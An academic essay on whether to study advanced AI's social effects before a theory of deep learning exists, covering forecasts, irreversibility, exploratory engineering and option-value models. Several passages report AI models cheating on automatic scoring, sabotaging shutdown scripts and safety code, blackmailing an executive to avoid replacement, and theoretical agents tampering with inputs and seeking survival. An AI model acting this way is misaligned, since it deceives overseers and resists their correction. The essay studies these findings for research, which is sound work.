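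The history of language models partly supports George. Since late 2022, they have attracted enormous public attention, and researchers have found and studied many of their faults. But Byrnes was writing about a different kind of AI, and his estimate of the time available is a guess about an algorithm nobody has yet. His point about attention is stronger. If people adapt only to problems they can see, someone has to be looking for those problems before the system works well.

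### Whether the technology can arrive before its theory

A technology can spread long before there is a theory of it, as the steam engine did between Newcomen's engine of 1712 and Carnot's book of 1824. People had to deal with the consequences in the meantime, and often needed a different theory to do so. After a series of fatal boiler explosions on American steamboats, the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia ran experiments in the 1830s, partly with government money. The experiments disproved a popular explanation, that water in an overheated boiler turned into explosive hydrogen. In 1852 Congress required regular boiler inspections and licences for steamboat engineers. Neither the experiments nor the law depended on Carnot's theory, which few engineers had read.

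Other technologies, such as radio, came after the theory behind them. James Clerk Maxwell published the equations that predict radio waves in 1865, Heinrich Hertz produced the waves in the late 1880s, and Guglielmo Marconi was sending messages with them by the mid-1890s. The steam engine therefore shows only that a technology can come before its theory. Whether it does depends on whether engineers can make progress by trial and error, which is easier with a boiler than with waves they can't see.

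Deep learning, like the steam engine, advanced before there was a full theory of it. In 2012 a neural network running on two graphics cards won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Engineers have since built far larger networks without the unified framework that Simon and colleagues were still calling for in 2026.

Theorists can already predict some things about these networks. They can work out how training proceeds in certain infinitely wide networks, because each weight barely changes and the equations become much simpler. Engineers can use a related theory to adjust the learning rate, the size of each correction during training, as a network gets wider, so that they can find good settings on a small network and use them on a large one. In 2022 researchers at Microsoft and OpenAI tuned a model with 40 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and transferred the settings to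 one with 6.7 billion. The larger model did better than the published results for a GPT-3 model of the same size.

Scaling laws, which researchers measure rather than derive, cover more of what companies want to know. DeepMind researchers fitted a widely used one in 2022:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became, and A, B, α and β are numbers fitted to experiments. The researchers put α at about 0.34, so doubling the number of parameters cuts the A/N^α term by about a fifth and leaves the rest of the error unchanged.

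Such curves can be very accurate. Soon after OpenAI began training GPT-4, it predicted the model's final error from smaller models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But small differences between fitted curves grow as the curves are extended. The DeepMind team estimated β at 0.28, while researchers who refitted data reconstructed from its charts in 2024 got about 0.37. If a company used a thousand times more text, the B/D^β term would fall to 14 per cent of its original value on the first estimate and 8 per cent on the second.

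A more serious limitation is that we can't tell from a smaller error in predicting text which tasks a model will be able to do. Suppose a task has ten steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time will finish the task about 11 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per step it will succeed 35 per cent of the time, and at 98 per cent, 82 per cent of the time. Steady improvement at the steps can therefore look like a sudden new ability, and people who don't know the steps will not expect it. In 2025 Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho analysed existing data on how performance at particular tasks changes with scale, and found a predictable trend in only 39 per cent of cases.

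Scaling laws are even less help in predicting how a model will behave. Also in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure computer code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, saying, for example, that AI should enslave humans. It did so about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions. The researchers had not expected this and found it by running the experiment.

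The second premise is therefore already true of today's AI. The last decade is evidence, though not conclusive, against Pei Wang's view that AGI will be different because nobody can build it without understanding it. Engineers can also understand a system well enough to build it and still lack a theory of what it will do. Everitt and colleagues point out that people might find an AGI's behaviour hard to predict even if they had its blueprint, because both the design and the behaviour could be very complex.

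A newer objection is that AI may produce the missing theory itself, now that it is solving major open problems in mathematics. This could shorten the wait considerably, but the same abilities could also speed up AI development, so advanced AI might still arrive before the theory. Also, nobody has yet defined good behaviour precisely enough to prove a theorem about it.

### How much time there is

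The case for starting now also depends on how soon advanced AI will arrive, and recent forecasts have mostly underestimated the pace of progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated progress the most, as were the general public. AI experts did better but still expected too little. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but a forecaster who assumed that anything they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have been quite accurate.

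AI's progress in mathematics was the biggest surprise. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one such problem in September 2026. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most people expected, but AI had scored 94 per cent by September.

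Todd gives two reasons for these mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd's early forecasts often fell halfway between the new trend and the old one. Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20 per cent, not from 10 to 12. Neither problem came from lacking a theory of deep learning, and trusting the recent trend would have avoided the first.

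Forecasters were right about some things. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7. The largest error was on a cybersecurity test, where forecasters expected 62 per cent and the models reached 82. Some forecasts also overestimated the speed of progress. One was *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of its creators, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the speed they had described, and later raised this to about 75 per cent.

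Todd also found, more importantly for impact analysis, that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. AI's abilities arrived earlier than expected but their economic effects did not, so a good forecast of what AI can do is a poor guide to when society will change. This delay gives economists and governments some extra time, but it offers much less protection against harms that need only one capable user, such as a cyberattack.

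People who follow AI closely still disagree about what comes next. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Patel, who hosted their debate, thought earlier in the year that superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away, but now expects it by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within six to 12 months and wants a pause.

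Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that society needs a plan in either case. Even on Erdil's numbers, there is a one in five chance that such AI will arrive in less time than the European Union took to pass the AI Act. But a very short timeline weakens the case for slow academic research. If Christiano is right, a five-year study of the labour market will be too late, and governments need emergency measures instead. Long studies are most useful if advanced AI is about five to 20 years away.

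A technology's *lead time* is the interval between the first serious analysis of its effects and its arrival. The length of the lead time matters less than how much work people do during it. I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, so AI has already had a lead time of about six decades. Few researchers worked on the subject for most of that time, and Legg complained in 2008 that academics generally avoided it.

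### What cannot be undone

Acting late, as regulators did with car exhaust, works only if the damage can still be repaired. *Social Control of Technological Risks* accepts this, and counts the clean-up as a success only if nature does not collapse suddenly or change permanently in the meantime. Some effects of AI do not meet this condition. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it cannot recall every copy. If an AI system or a small group seized lasting control of a country, people might never be able to correct the mistake. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls such challenges "forks in the road of human progress" and argues that many will not go well unless people prepare in advance. Its examples include new weapons, the rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space.

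Early action can be irreversible too. A law may create an agency or protect an industry that later resists change, and patients may die waiting for a medicine that AI could have helped to discover. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to keep choices open, which does not always mean restricting a technology. It is a better reason to do research, because publishing a study of possible effects seldom closes off any choice, unless the study shows people how to do harm.

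Another objection is that people should leave difficult problems to future AI systems, which may analyse them much better. This makes sense for problems that can wait until such systems exist and are trustworthy, but not for deciding how to build the systems or who should control them. Some rules may also be easier to agree on early. For example, countries have more reason to accept a fair way of sharing the resources of space while they do not yet know which of them will get there first.

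People often disagree about whether a particular change is permanent, and early analysis can help settle the question. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that they urged governments to act. If they are right about the explosion, the third premise is a strong reason to begin before there is a theory. If AI spreads as slowly as most technologies have, people will have more chances to correct what goes wrong.

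### Whether early analysis changes the research

Even if the first three premises are true, early analysis could still be useless if nobody did anything differently because of it. Some evidence suggests that researchers did. Everitt and colleagues compared the AGI safety research agendas that several organisations had published by 2018. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, began with abstract questions about ideal reasoners. Later agendas, including ones from OpenAI and DeepMind, turned safety concerns into problems that engineers could test on ordinary machine-learning systems, such as a system collecting its reward without doing what people wanted or resisting being switched off.

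This does not prove that the early writers caused the later work. Engineers who train a program with rewards soon see it earn them in unintended ways, and they might have started studying the problem without hearing of superintelligence. The early writers also had little effect on research about society. Of the agendas that Everitt and colleagues compared, only the Future of Life Institute's covered the legal, economic, political and military consequences of AGI.

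Early analysis can also suggest alternative designs. Everitt and colleagues report the engineer Eric Drexler's view that AI research, increasingly automated with specialised tools, could become superhumanly capable without any single system that makes long-term plans, and that this might avoid some of the dangers. Critics replied that companies would have strong incentives to make the tools more general. Neither side needed a theory of neural networks to make its case, and engineers could use the arguments to choose between designs.

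Byrnes wanted a similar change in brain-inspired AI. He thought the cortex mainly learns about the world, while older parts of the brain, such as the hypothalamus, supply the drives that make people seek food or friendship. He was studying those drives in the hope of learning how to give a machine good motives, and he urged George to help solve that problem before returning to the cortex. If Byrnes is right that work on the cortex will hardly help with motives, the order of research matters a great deal. But if the two are hard to separate, as Wang would expect, researchers who put off the cortex will also delay what they need to know about motives.

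Changing the research does not always make it safer. In his thesis, Legg praised the Singularity Institute for its work on the dangers of advanced AI. In 2010, through one of the institute's conferences, he and Demis Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel, who became one of DeepMind's first investors. Fear of what others might build was also one motive for founding OpenAI in 2015. People who warned about advanced AI therefore helped persuade others that it was possible and worth building. The fourth premise is true, but supporters of early analysis also need to show that its influence does more good than harm.

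## What can be inferred about a technology before its theory is complete

Early analysis helps only if some of its conclusions are right, so its supporters need a reliable way to reason about machines that nobody can build yet. The best-developed method is *exploratory engineering*. Foresight Institute's *Some terms used in discussing nanotechnology and other anticipated technologies* defines it as the design and analysis of systems that are possible in theory but cannot be built with current tools. Eric Drexler named the method and applied it mainly to molecular machines. According to *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, these machines do not obviously break any physical law but still face difficulties.

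Drexler's three rules, quoted in Goodreads' *Radical Abundance Quotes*, are to study systems of a kind that current tools cannot build, to ask only questions that current science can answer, and to think like an engineer. Thinking like an engineer mostly means allowing a margin for error. If a prediction might be wrong by 10 per cent for reasons nobody understands, a scientist would try to find the reasons, but an engineer can add a 50 per cent margin of safety and proceed.

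### From known laws to future machines

In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman argued that people should be able to write all 24 volumes of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin. The pages would have to shrink by a factor of 25,000 in each direction. The smallest dots in the encyclopaedia's pictures would then be about 8 nanometres wide and cover about 1,000 atoms of metal, which is enough to make a readable mark. Feynman could work this out without knowing which tool would do the writing. In 2007, Israeli scientists fitted the whole Hebrew Bible into an area smaller than a pinhead.

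Early work on space travel went further, because it also told engineers what to build. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for the speed a rocket can gain:

Δv = v · ln(m₀/m₁)

Here v is the speed of the exhaust, and m₀ and m₁ are the rocket's mass with and without its fuel. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Hydrogen burning in oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres per second, so the rocket has to weigh about eight times as much with fuel as without it. With gunpowder, which gives about 1 kilometre per second, it would have to weigh 12,000 times as much. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes Drexler explaining that engineers of the early 20th century could also estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures.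 They lacked only the skill to make them, and were confident that multistage rockets could reach orbit.

A claim that something is possible needs only one design that would work, but a claim about what will happen whatever people build must hold for every design that the known laws allow. Tsiolkovsky was right to reject gunpowder, but rejecting all solid fuels would have been wrong, because NASA's Scout rocket put a satellite into orbit in 1961 using solid fuel in all four stages.

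Alan Turing's work on computation in the 1930s passes the stricter test. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that ran the checker on its own code and then did the opposite of what the checker predicted, running forever if the prediction was that it would stop and stopping otherwise. The checker would be wrong about that program. This limit applies to every digital computer built since, whatever hardware it uses.

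Quantum computing shows how such results can help people prepare. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found an algorithm with which a large quantum computer could break widely used encryption. In 2024, before anyone had built such a computer, the US standards agency published its first replacements for that encryption.

These examples are all successes. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), which uses Tsiolkovsky to defend the method, acknowledges that it selected its cases and that the failures might make the record look much worse. The method also works better for some kinds of system than for others. In passages reproduced by Farnam Street, Drexler explains that engineers make systems predictable by using well-understood parts, wide margins and separate modules. Weather and protein folding are hard to predict because they are spontaneous processes, not designed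 in this way. A neural network learns its parameters from data, so it has more in common with the weather than with a rocket.

### Applying the method to AI

In 2014, Luke Muehlhauser and Bill Hibbard extended the method to AI in *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that engineers can test or verify only a particular system that already exists. They wanted to use the mathematical structure of future systems to predict how whole classes of them would behave. Their precedent was the work of the computer scientist Butler Lampson, who in 1973 used theoretical models to identify the problem of stopping a program from leaking the data it handles.

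They relied on AIXI, the ideal agent that considers every computable world and gives simpler ones more weight. A world that takes ten more bits to describe, for example, starts with about a thousandth of the weight. In a simplified form, the value of a history h, meaning everything the agent has done and seen so far, is

v(h) = w · u(h) + max over a of Σ ρ(o | h, a) · v(h, a, o)

Here u(h) is the utility of the present moment and w is the weight given to that moment. For each possible action a, the agent multiplies the probability ρ of each observation o that might follow by the value of the longer history, and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total.

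Because AIXI is uncomputable, Muehlhauser and Hibbard restricted exploratory engineering to finite versions. A rough approximation of AIXI can play Pac-Man. They accepted that such models might never lead to useful designs, which partly answers Wang's objection that AIXI is the wrong model of intelligence. They wanted the models to reveal problems that engineers could look for in other systems.

### Agents that can alter their own inputs

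*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) considers what agents like AIXI would do if they could control what they observe. It assumes that the agent maximises its expected utility and has all the computing power it needs. Between the agent and the world is a "delusion box", which the agent can program to change any observation before it arrives. The agent does not know about the box at first, but explores until it is sure enough that the box exists.

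Suppose the agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box's existence, and r the average reward it expects from doing its job honestly. If it programs the box to show a reward of 1 every time, it can expect at least P. If it leaves the box alone, it can expect at most P·r + (1 − P), even if it would get full reward in every world without a box. Using the box is therefore better once

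P > 1/(2 − r)

An agent that expects a reward of 0.5 from honest work will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure the box exists. If it expects 0.9, it has to be about 91 per cent sure. Once it uses the box, its reward no longer depends on whether it does what its designers wanted.

Agents with other aims do much the same. One has a single goal, judges success by its observations, and values success half as much for each step of delay. If it can fake success in two steps but would need five to actually achieve the goal, it will use the box once P exceeds one in eight. An agent that seeks only to predict its inputs will replace them with something easy to predict. An agent that seeks knowledge is the exception, because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself and so has little use for the box. Ring and Orseau concluded that this kind of agent might be best suited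 to be an AGI, but an agent interested only in knowledge would have no reason to care what its experiments did to people.

In a further version of the model, the world can also change the agent's program. An agent that can already give itself full reward at every step has nothing more to gain, and it can lose reward only if its program is changed so that it stops doing this. In a simplified case, where the only alternative to the original program is a "simpleton" that always receives zero reward, the ideal reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive.

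Ring and Orseau called most of these results arguments rather than proofs. The conclusions cover a wide class of agents, but not every design the known laws allow. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) describes one that avoids the problem. Hibbard could judge that his dogs were happy while they were out of sight because he relied on a mental model of the world rather than on what he could see. An agent that judges outcomes the same way gains nothing by faking its observations, since the fakes make its model less accurate without improving the world in that model.

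The design requires that the agent know something about its environment in advance, that it have its own utility function rather than a reward from outside, and that this function depend on its internal model. The first requirement is the most awkward, because an agent that learns its own model will not have a ready-made concept of "human". Designers have to supply descriptions or pictures and hope that they match something in the model. Hibbard showed that the idea worked in two small examples but did not prove that it works for a broad class of agents. He did prove, under some standard assumptions, that an agent able to rewrite its utility function would choose not to, which supports Muehlhauser's claim that advanced systems would protect their final goals.

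The researcher Daniel Dewey found a related problem with agents that depend on people for their rewards. Such an agent has a reason to replace those people with a mechanism that delivers rewards more reliably. Dewey instead proposed agents that learn from evidence what people value, so the formal work suggested a line of research as well as a danger.

### Why different goals might lead to the same means

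Whether its goal is to cure a disease or win at chess, an agent can achieve little after people switch it off, and it can usually achieve more with extra money, computing power or influence. Omohundro and Bostrom therefore expected the *convergent instrumental goals*, or shared means, that Muehlhauser described to Wang. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) gives the example of a chess machine that takes apart infrastructure and human bodies to get material for more circuits. Hibbard preferred the term "unintended instrumental actions" because the machine needs no drive to acquire anything. He thought self-driving cars of the time were safe from this fault because their simple models of the world could not represent an action that would manipulate or threaten humanity.

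*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of this argument into theorems. It uses a standard model, the Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions. A goal assigns a reward to each state, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that earns as much reward as possible. The paper defines the power of a state, roughly, as the average reward an agent could earn from there across many goals. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect 1/2, an agent that can choose between two states can expect 2/3, and an agent that can choose among three can expect 3/4.

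Suppose an agent that cares about its long-run average reward can either accept shutdown, which is one permanent state, or stay on and settle in any of three others. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six, and in the other 18 the agent does best by staying on. The proof generalises this by showing that whenever a goal favours shutdown, swapping two of the rewards produces a goal that favours staying on, so goals that favour shutdown can never be in the majority. For the same reason, avoiding immediate death is best under most possible goals in Pac-Man, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

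Turner and colleagues noted that their theorems cover only optimal policies in fully observable worlds with a finite number of states. They also noted that the theorems do not show when an agent that gains power takes it from others. "Most" in the theorems means most ways of rearranging the rewards, with each way counted equally.

The last limit leads to the main criticism, which is that results about all possible goals may have little bearing on trained systems, because engineers do not pick goals at random. Most possible settings of a language model's parameters would produce gibberish, yet training reliably finds settings that produce good English. Training might likewise find the minority of goals that do not favour seeking power. Turner and colleagues accepted that designers try to choose good rewards, but thought that rewards without bad incentives might be hard to find.

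Later work tried to close the gap. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the results beyond optimal agents to many others that people could redirect from one outcome to another by changing a setting. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) assumed that an agent learned one of the goals that fit the rewards it received in training, and proved that it would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. This second result responds directly to the criticism, but it depends on simplifying assumptions about what training does, which is what a theory of deep learning would have to explain.

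Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises a different objection, that power can be useful to an agent that does not pursue it. Money would help him achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Predicting a catastrophe therefore also requires showing that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, and Thorstad finds no good argument for this in the theorems or in the usual informal case. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) agrees that the theorems make restrictive assumptions, but still finds power to be a convergent goal, to different degrees, under several other definitions. This is compatible with Thorstad's position because the paper does not try to show that the result would be a catastrophe.

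### How the predictions compare with current models

The prediction about tampering has held up best. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 often cheated on tasks with automatic scoring. In one task, which was to write faster code, o3 found the answer the scoring program had already worked out, returned it, and disabled part of the timing. It cheated in about 30 per cent of attempts at one set of research tasks but in only 0.7 per cent of attempts at a larger set of mostly software tasks. METR thought the likely explanation was that o3 could see the scoring code in the first set and usually not in the second. This fits Ring and Orseau's argument that an agent uses the box only after finding out that it probably exists.

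Later in 2025 Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the tasks in one set. Hiding the tests almost eliminated the cheating.

The formal argument still gets a good deal wrong about these models. An ideal reward-seeker that had found the box would use it every time, but o3 left the scoring alone in about 70 per cent of its attempts at the research tasks. The models' training was also over, so they had no reward to gain and were probably repeating habits that had earned rewards during training. Ring and Orseau therefore predicted the right kind of behaviour from an incorrect mechanism, much as Carnot did with caloric.

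The formal work also missed an important side effect of learning to cheat. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported training a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in other ways, and in 12 per cent of trials it tried to sabotage code meant for safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting largely stopped the cheating from leading to other misbehaviour. The researchers found this remedy by experiment, and it is nothing like Hibbard's.

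One common prediction, that an AI would ignore any social norm its instructions left out, has mostly failed. Hibbard expected this of an AI instructed to "Maximize profits". The computer scientist Stuart Russell similarly imagined a machine that, when asked to cure cancer quickly, gave everyone tumours to test more drugs. Thorstad put this case to GPT-4o, an older model, which refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Language models learn a great deal about norms from text and training, so their instructions don't have to include every norm.

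However, a model's good answer in conversation is weak evidence of how it will act during a task. METR asked o3 ten times whether the user would want this kind of cheating, and it answered no every time. Russell may still be right that understanding is not enough, even though his example was wrong about what machines would understand.

The evidence on shutdown is harder to interpret. In May 2025 Palisade Research reported that the model o3 had sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then clarified in the instructions that shutdown took priority over finishing the task, and the resistance disappeared. They concluded that the models had been confused about which instruction took priority. Palisade later found resistance in several newer models even under clearer instructions, but the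 rate varied greatly with the wording. An agent that valued survival as a means to its goals should not be so sensitive to wording, although one that valued finishing the task might be.

In June 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models in a fictional company where an executive planned to replace the AI, and the AI had found evidence of the executive's affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. These results fit the idea of convergent goals, but also the simpler explanation that the models were continuing a story whose set-up made the ending obvious. In another version, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that the situation was a test.

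The broad prediction that advanced AI will seek power is still too vague to judge, because it does not specify how much power, how far a system will sacrifice other goals to get it, or how capable the system must be before the prediction applies. Supporters can dismiss a model that accepts shutdown as not advanced enough, and critics can attribute a model's resistance to its instructions. Krakovna and Kramar's version is easier to test because it concerns a trained agent facing a specific choice. Researchers could train many small agents on the same rewards, offer each a new way to avoid shutdown, and count how many take it.

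### From what is possible to what is likely

We can know what a machine could do without knowing how soon anyone will build it. The economist Robin Hanson admired Drexler's engineering, but objected in *My Critique Of Drexler* that Drexler's conclusions about molecular manufacturing were consistent with either a sudden revolution or several more centuries of steady progress. Hanson guessed that the technology would take one to three centuries. A reader replied that this estimate assumed human minds would do the work, and that machine intelligence could make it much faster.

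Epoch AI proposes to deal with this by stating the assumptions about AI openly. An analyst would define a technology, assume a number of AI workers with given abilities and equipment, and estimate how long they would need to develop it. Damon Binder has done something similar for energy, and found that a simple solar power system built by abundant robots could double in size within weeks. Changing the assumptions shows which ones affect the estimate most, but someone still has to judge how likely they are to hold.

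Society's response is even harder to derive. Drexler expected that molecular manufacturing would make people so rich that they would have little reason to fight over resources. Hanson answered that most economists had long ago given up the idea that people stop wanting more once they have "enough", and that countries with less energy or worse designs would still be relatively poor. Economists can look for evidence in how people have behaved as they became richer, but nobody can work out the answer from the physics of molecular machines.

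## A simple model of when waiting pays

Early conclusions about a technology are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so whether to look for them now depends partly on how much better a later attempt would be. Economists have studied a similar choice since the 1970s, when some asked whether governments should build on wild land immediately or wait until they knew more about what building would destroy.

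### What an open choice is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that people can preserve or develop. Development is permanent, but people who preserve the land can still develop it later, once they know more about its value. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Both papers concluded that when one choice is irreversible and more information will come later, the reversible choice is worth more than a comparison of average outcomes suggests. The extra amount, called *option value*, is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more.

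A company deciding whether to publish the weights of an AI model faces the same kind of choice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that publication brings society 100 in benefits if the model is harmless and does 80 in harm if it is dangerous, and that the two are equally likely. Publishing now is worth 10 on average, which is better than never publishing. Suppose also that a year of testing would show whether the model is dangerous, but that the delay would reduce the benefit of a harmless model to 90. If the company waited and published only a harmless model, the average value would be 45, which is 35 more than publishing now.

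This gain disappears if the company can reverse its decision, for example by offering the model only through its own servers and withdrawing it after a year if it proves dangerous. If a dangerous model did 6 worth of damage in that year, releasing it at once would be worth 47 on average, slightly more than waiting. Waiting is also pointless if nobody learns anything in the meantime, as *Quasi-option value*, an OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis, points out.

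Henry proved that people who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they do not mind risk. But an irreversible choice can still be right, as Fisher and Hanemann (1985) emphasised in *Quasi-Option Value*. If the model had only a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, publishing it now would be worth 91 and waiting would be worth 85.5. The original results assumed either an all-or-nothing choice or benefits that rise in proportion to the amount of development. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that the results hold much more widely, and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice.

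Option value can favour delaying a rule as well as a technology, because a rule may force companies to spend money they can't recover. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, gives the example of a policy that costs $2 billion and prevents pollution that would do $2.5 billion of harm on average. In ten years, people will know whether each ton of pollution does 50 per cent less harm than they now estimate or 50 per cent more. If 2 per cent of the pollutant disappears each year, waiting to find out is better by $87 million. If only 1 per cent disappears, the damage is harder to reverse, and adopting the policy now is better by $162 million.

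Greater uncertainty can strengthen the case for delaying a rule. If the harm per ton could turn out to be either zero or twice the current estimate, waiting gains $506 million. The average harm is the same as before, but the government would now lose more by acting immediately if the pollution proved harmless. If the pollution proves very harmful, the government can still adopt the policy after ten years. That assumption is reasonable for a pollutant that builds up slowly, but not for an AI system that could do permanent damage within those ten years.

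### Whether waiting brings information

Fisher and Hanemann distinguished information that people can get only by going ahead with development from information they can get in other ways. An oil company has to drill a test well to find out whether there is oil under the seabed, but biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without cutting the forest down. The case for some development is stronger when people can learn only by going ahead.

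Economists who study AI disagree about which kind of information matters more. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that people gradually learn whether AI will cause a disaster, regardless of how much they use it. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so it is best to adopt AI slowly at first and faster later. If a disaster would be very damaging, AI that improves faster should generally spread more slowly, partly because more capable AI would do more damage, and partly because fast growth puts most of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay loses little of their total value.

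In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes instead that people discover the harms by using AI. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that using AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, with a 40 per cent chance that it also does damage of 3 in each period. Using it in the first period loses 0.2 on average. But people then know whether it is harmful and can continue only if it is safe, which gains 0.6 on average in the second period. Adopting AI quickly is therefore better than not using it at all. If people could not stop using it, they would lose 0.4 on average over the two periods.

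A limited trial is a compromise between these approaches. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator should either allow a system's release or first require a test with a small number of users and use the results to decide whether to permit a wider release. They give the example of Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict its Claude Mythos model to selected organisations. A trial can reveal that a model is good at hacking, but it can reveal little about effects that appear only when most firms use AI, such as mass unemployment.

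Delaying the technology also harms people who need it soon. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers the interests of people alive today and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In many of Bostrom's models, it is best to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. A brief pause would leave little time to study the effects on society once the system existed, which is a reason to start studying them earlier.

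All these models are about using or restricting a technology. They give little reason to postpone impact analysis, because analysis rarely rules out a choice and may provide the information people are waiting for. A better reason to wait would be that early studies take too many resources for their chance of success.

### A worked example

Suppose that a useful analysis of a technology's effects is worth V = 100 and that each attempt to produce one costs c = 5. An attempt succeeds with chance a = 0.2 before there is a theory and b = 0.8 afterwards. The theory arrives in time to be of use with chance q. These numbers are invented for illustration. People can make only an early attempt, wait for the theory, or do both, which means trying early and then trying again if the first attempt fails and the theory arrives. On average, these are worth:

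Early work alone: aV − c = 15

Waiting: q(bV − c) = 75q

Both: aV − c + (1 − a)q(bV − c) = 15 + 60q

| Chance that the theory arrives in time (q) | Early work alone | Waiting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15 | 7.5 | 21 |
| 0.2 | 15 | 15 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 37.5 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 15 | 67.5 | 69 |

Early work alone beats waiting only if 15 is more than 75q, which means q is below 0.2. Someone who could make only one attempt should therefore wait unless the theory is very likely to come too late. But people can usually make two attempts, and making both beats waiting by 15 − 15q. The early attempt is worth 15 by itself, and we subtract 15q because it may succeed and make a later attempt unnecessary.

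Early work may also do harm, for instance by spreading false alarms. If the average harm is h, then h must be less than 15 − 15q for doing both to be better than waiting. At q = 0.5, that limit is 7.5, or one and a half times the cost of the attempt.

Early work could also lower q by taking money and researchers away from the theory. Waiting is worth 37.5 at q = 0.5, while doing both is worth 15 + 60q at the lower value of q. Doing both is therefore better unless the early work reduces the theory's chance of arriving in time by at least a quarter, to 0.375 or less. That seems unlikely if economists do the early work and computer scientists develop the theory, but it could happen if the same few people had to do both jobs.

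Most disagreements about waiting are about one of these quantities. Pei Wang's claim that early analysts study the wrong kind of machine implies that a is low. At q = 0.5, with the other numbers unchanged, early work is worth adding only if a is above 0.08, so someone who thinks early work has a 5 per cent chance of success should wait. Supporters of exploratory engineering think a is higher, at least for questions about what is possible. The value of b depends on how much a theory of AI would reveal about AI's effects on society. If those effects depend mostly on how firms and governments behave, b may be only slightly higher than a, and there is less reason to wait.

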